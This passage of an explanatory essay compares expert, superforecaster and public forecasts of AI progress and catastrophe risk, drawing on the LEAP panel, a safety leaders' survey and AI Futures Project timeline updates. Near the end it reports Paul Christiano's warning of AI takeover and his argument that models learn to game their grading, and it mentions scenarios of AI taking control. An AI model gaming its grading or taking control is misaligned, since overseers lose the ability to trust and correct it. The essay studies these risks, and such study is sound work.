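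Personality might also matter. The organisers noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, so they could have been more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, and there are other possible explanations. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who were used to working through many questions, whereas the concerned participants came mainly from research. If conscientiousness did make people sceptical, the more conscientious members of each group should also give lower estimates than their colleagues, but with eleven people on each side, the project was too small to test this.

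## Expert forecasts as AI advanced, 2025 to 2026

If concerned and sceptical experts disagree because they have too little evidence, fast progress in AI should bring them closer together. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate lasted only months, which was too short to test this. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. It began in June 2025 and published its first results that November.

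### Who is on the panel

Earlier surveys mostly sampled authors from AI conferences. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy organisations, added people from TIME's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. The policy researchers come from organisations as different as the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and AI Now, which focuses mainly on the power of AI companies.

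The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy.

Only about 7% of the people on the institute's lists (280 of 4,013) completed a survey, roughly half the response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The other experts presumably joined through recommendations or the TIME lists. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those first invited but 28% of those who responded. The institute defined such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When Murphy and colleagues reduced these people's weight to match their share of the invitations, the overall results barely changed.

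That check covered forecasts about topics such as work and electricity. Ties to effective altruism may affect forecasts of catastrophe more, though the effect on the average could still be modest. If people with such ties gave a mean risk of 20% and everyone else gave 5%, cutting the share of people with ties from 28% to 14% would lower the overall mean from 9.2% to 7.1%. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. For example, economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month may take it more seriously than economists who decline.

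The panel also has few people from the leading laboratories, who are the most likely to have seen unreleased models. They made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded.

### Nine months of progress

In its first survey, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

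| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters had most often chosen "technology of the decade", but by 2026 they too most often chose "technology of the century". They moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. One would expect this if both groups were responding to the same evidence and the superforecasters had further to move.

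About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier individual forecast, but 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Little, if any, news from those nine months seems to justify expecting much less of AI, so some of this movement is probably noise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeatedly surveying the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise, but that will take more than two rounds.

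Superforecasters had also come to expect AGI about as soon as experts did. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026, the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

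Both groups may still have underestimated how fast AI would advance. They predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. In the panel's early surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

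Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, says he also expected too little progress.

Superforecasters' forecasts of AI's impact had risen the most, but this doesn't show that they became more worried. Silver's scale measures the size of a technology's effects, and electricity ranks high on it though it never threatened human survival. In the same spring survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

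### Predicting the panel's own verdict

The panel's most quoted early result meant something different from what the institute first reported. The question described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, including a slow one in which AI is a useful assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at most kinds of work. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

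But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose Priya is sure that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Omar thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. He also answers 23% if he gives the average share he expects, but zero if he gives the most likely share. Forecasters can therefore give the same answer while holding quite different beliefs, or share a belief but answer differently because they interpret the question differently.

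After critics pointed this out online, the institute corrected its wording. By early December 2025 its report stated that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the design, saying it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question too vague for any official statistic to settle. That is a real advantage, and the tournament's reciprocal scoring had a similar purpose, but a forecast of how many panellists will choose a scenario is still not a probability that the scenario will happen.

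Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots can make coffee. Anyone who expected less had no accurate option. The same author replied that people only had to choose the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Since most forecasters have underestimated AI, the lack of a slower option probably matters less than it seemed in 2025.

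### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

The three scenarios mattered more in the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' median answers.

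| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are probabilities, so the criticism of the earlier question does not apply to them. But the 28% and 23% are predicted shares of a vote, so they cannot serve as weights for combining the probabilities into one overall estimate.

Even LEAP's 10% estimate, which assumes rapid progress, is slightly below the 12% that AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave for the same kind of catastrophe without that assumption. Those specialists had not yet seen ChatGPT, so the later estimates should be higher if news about AI's abilities were the main influence. The difference more likely arose because LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers and recruited its forecasters differently.

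The institute's written summary gives median estimates of catastrophe only for experts, so it does not show whether superforecasters' estimates have moved closer to the experts' since 2022. For a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters put the chance at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

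People who think extinction unlikely can therefore be quite sure that AI will do serious harm. A catastrophe killing 10% of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as the smallest disaster in that question. Panellists disagreed about how easily a bad event could grow to that size, and some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules.

The experts mostly agreed that faster progress would raise the risk, because it would leave policy and society less time to adapt. They also expected faster progress to bring larger benefits. In the tenth survey, in June and July, the median expert forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

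### The survey of safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people leading work on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability given for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

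The safety leaders' figure of 25% is more than twelve times LEAP's median for slow progress but only two and a half times its median for rapid progress. The rapid figure is the fairer comparison because the safety leaders expected AI to advance quickly. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, although their definition, unlike LEAP's, included physical jobs. Different expectations about speed therefore explain much of the apparent gap.

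The two surveys also covered different outcomes. The leaders' survey counts a future in which AI systems take control and most people live on, while LEAP's leaves that out but includes a pandemic made with AI that kills a billion people before humanity recovers, which the leaders' survey does not count. The leaders' question did not specify AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad thing.

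Two earlier results suggest that these definitions matter less than who answered. In 2023, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a question close to the leaders', about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and their median answer was 5%. In the 2023 debate, the concerned group, who were much like the leaders, gave a median of 32% on a stricter version of LEAP's question, about AI killing more than 60% of humanity.

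The comparison is rough, because both results are from 2023 and the debate's concerned group was small and hand-picked. LEAP could use data it already has to make a better comparison, between its experts with ties to effective altruism and its other experts. If the first group gave much higher estimates on identical questions in the same month, differences in definition could not explain the gap.

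The summit's organisers also chose from a narrow group. One commenter complained that they had invited people who largely shared an outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The memos had urged more work on the danger that a small group of people would use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. It is unclear whether such a seizure of power would count as "human disempowerment", so some of the 25% may reflect danger from other people.

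### The forecasts of November 2026

LEAP's latest published forecasts are from the summer of 2026, and some forecasters have changed their minds considerably since. The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its members revise their forecasts every few months. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates hardly changed in August.

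Forecasts changed more on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

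Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which put the company five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

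*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If Sentinel was responding to the same estimate from METR, its revision adds little independent support.

Both groups were forecasting when AI would reach a given level of ability. In Toronto that month, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which also depends on what such systems would do. He argued that training rewards models for scoring well, which is different from helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Someone could accept all of the AI Futures Project's dates and still think developers will fix this problem in time.

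### Why faster progress may not bring agreement

A person's estimate of the risk depends partly on how likely they think rapid progress is:

risk = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose Erin puts the risk at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not, like the median LEAP expert, while Tomas puts it at 40% and 5%. At first both see a 20% chance of rapid progress, so Erin's overall risk estimate is 3.6% and Tomas's is 12%. Then both see the same improvements in AI and raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%. Erin's estimate rises to 6.8% and Tomas's to 26%. They still agree about the speed of progress, but the gap between their risk estimates has grown from about 8 percentage points to 19.

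Growing disagreement about danger is therefore not a sign that either side is ignoring the evidence. Erin and Tomas can learn a lot about s from progress in AI, but much less about a. To come closer to agreeing, they would need evidence about what very capable systems do when people try to correct them, or about how well institutions cope.

Safety leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk. With 59 people, the true correlation could be zero. It might be stronger in a group with more varied expectations, since half of these leaders expected AGI between 2031 and 2036. Yet the middle half of their risk estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, so people whose dates for AGI were within a few years of each other could still differ more than threefold on the risk.

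Economic forecasts follow a similar pattern. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

LEAP plans to repeat its earlier questions as the panel continues, which would allow a direct test of whether AI progress reduces disagreement about catastrophe. If panellists' estimates of catastrophe in the rapid scenario drew closer together as AI advanced, they would be learning from that progress about AI's danger as well as its speed. If their dates for AGI converged but those estimates stayed as far apart as before, more progress of the same kind would be unlikely to settle the disagreement.
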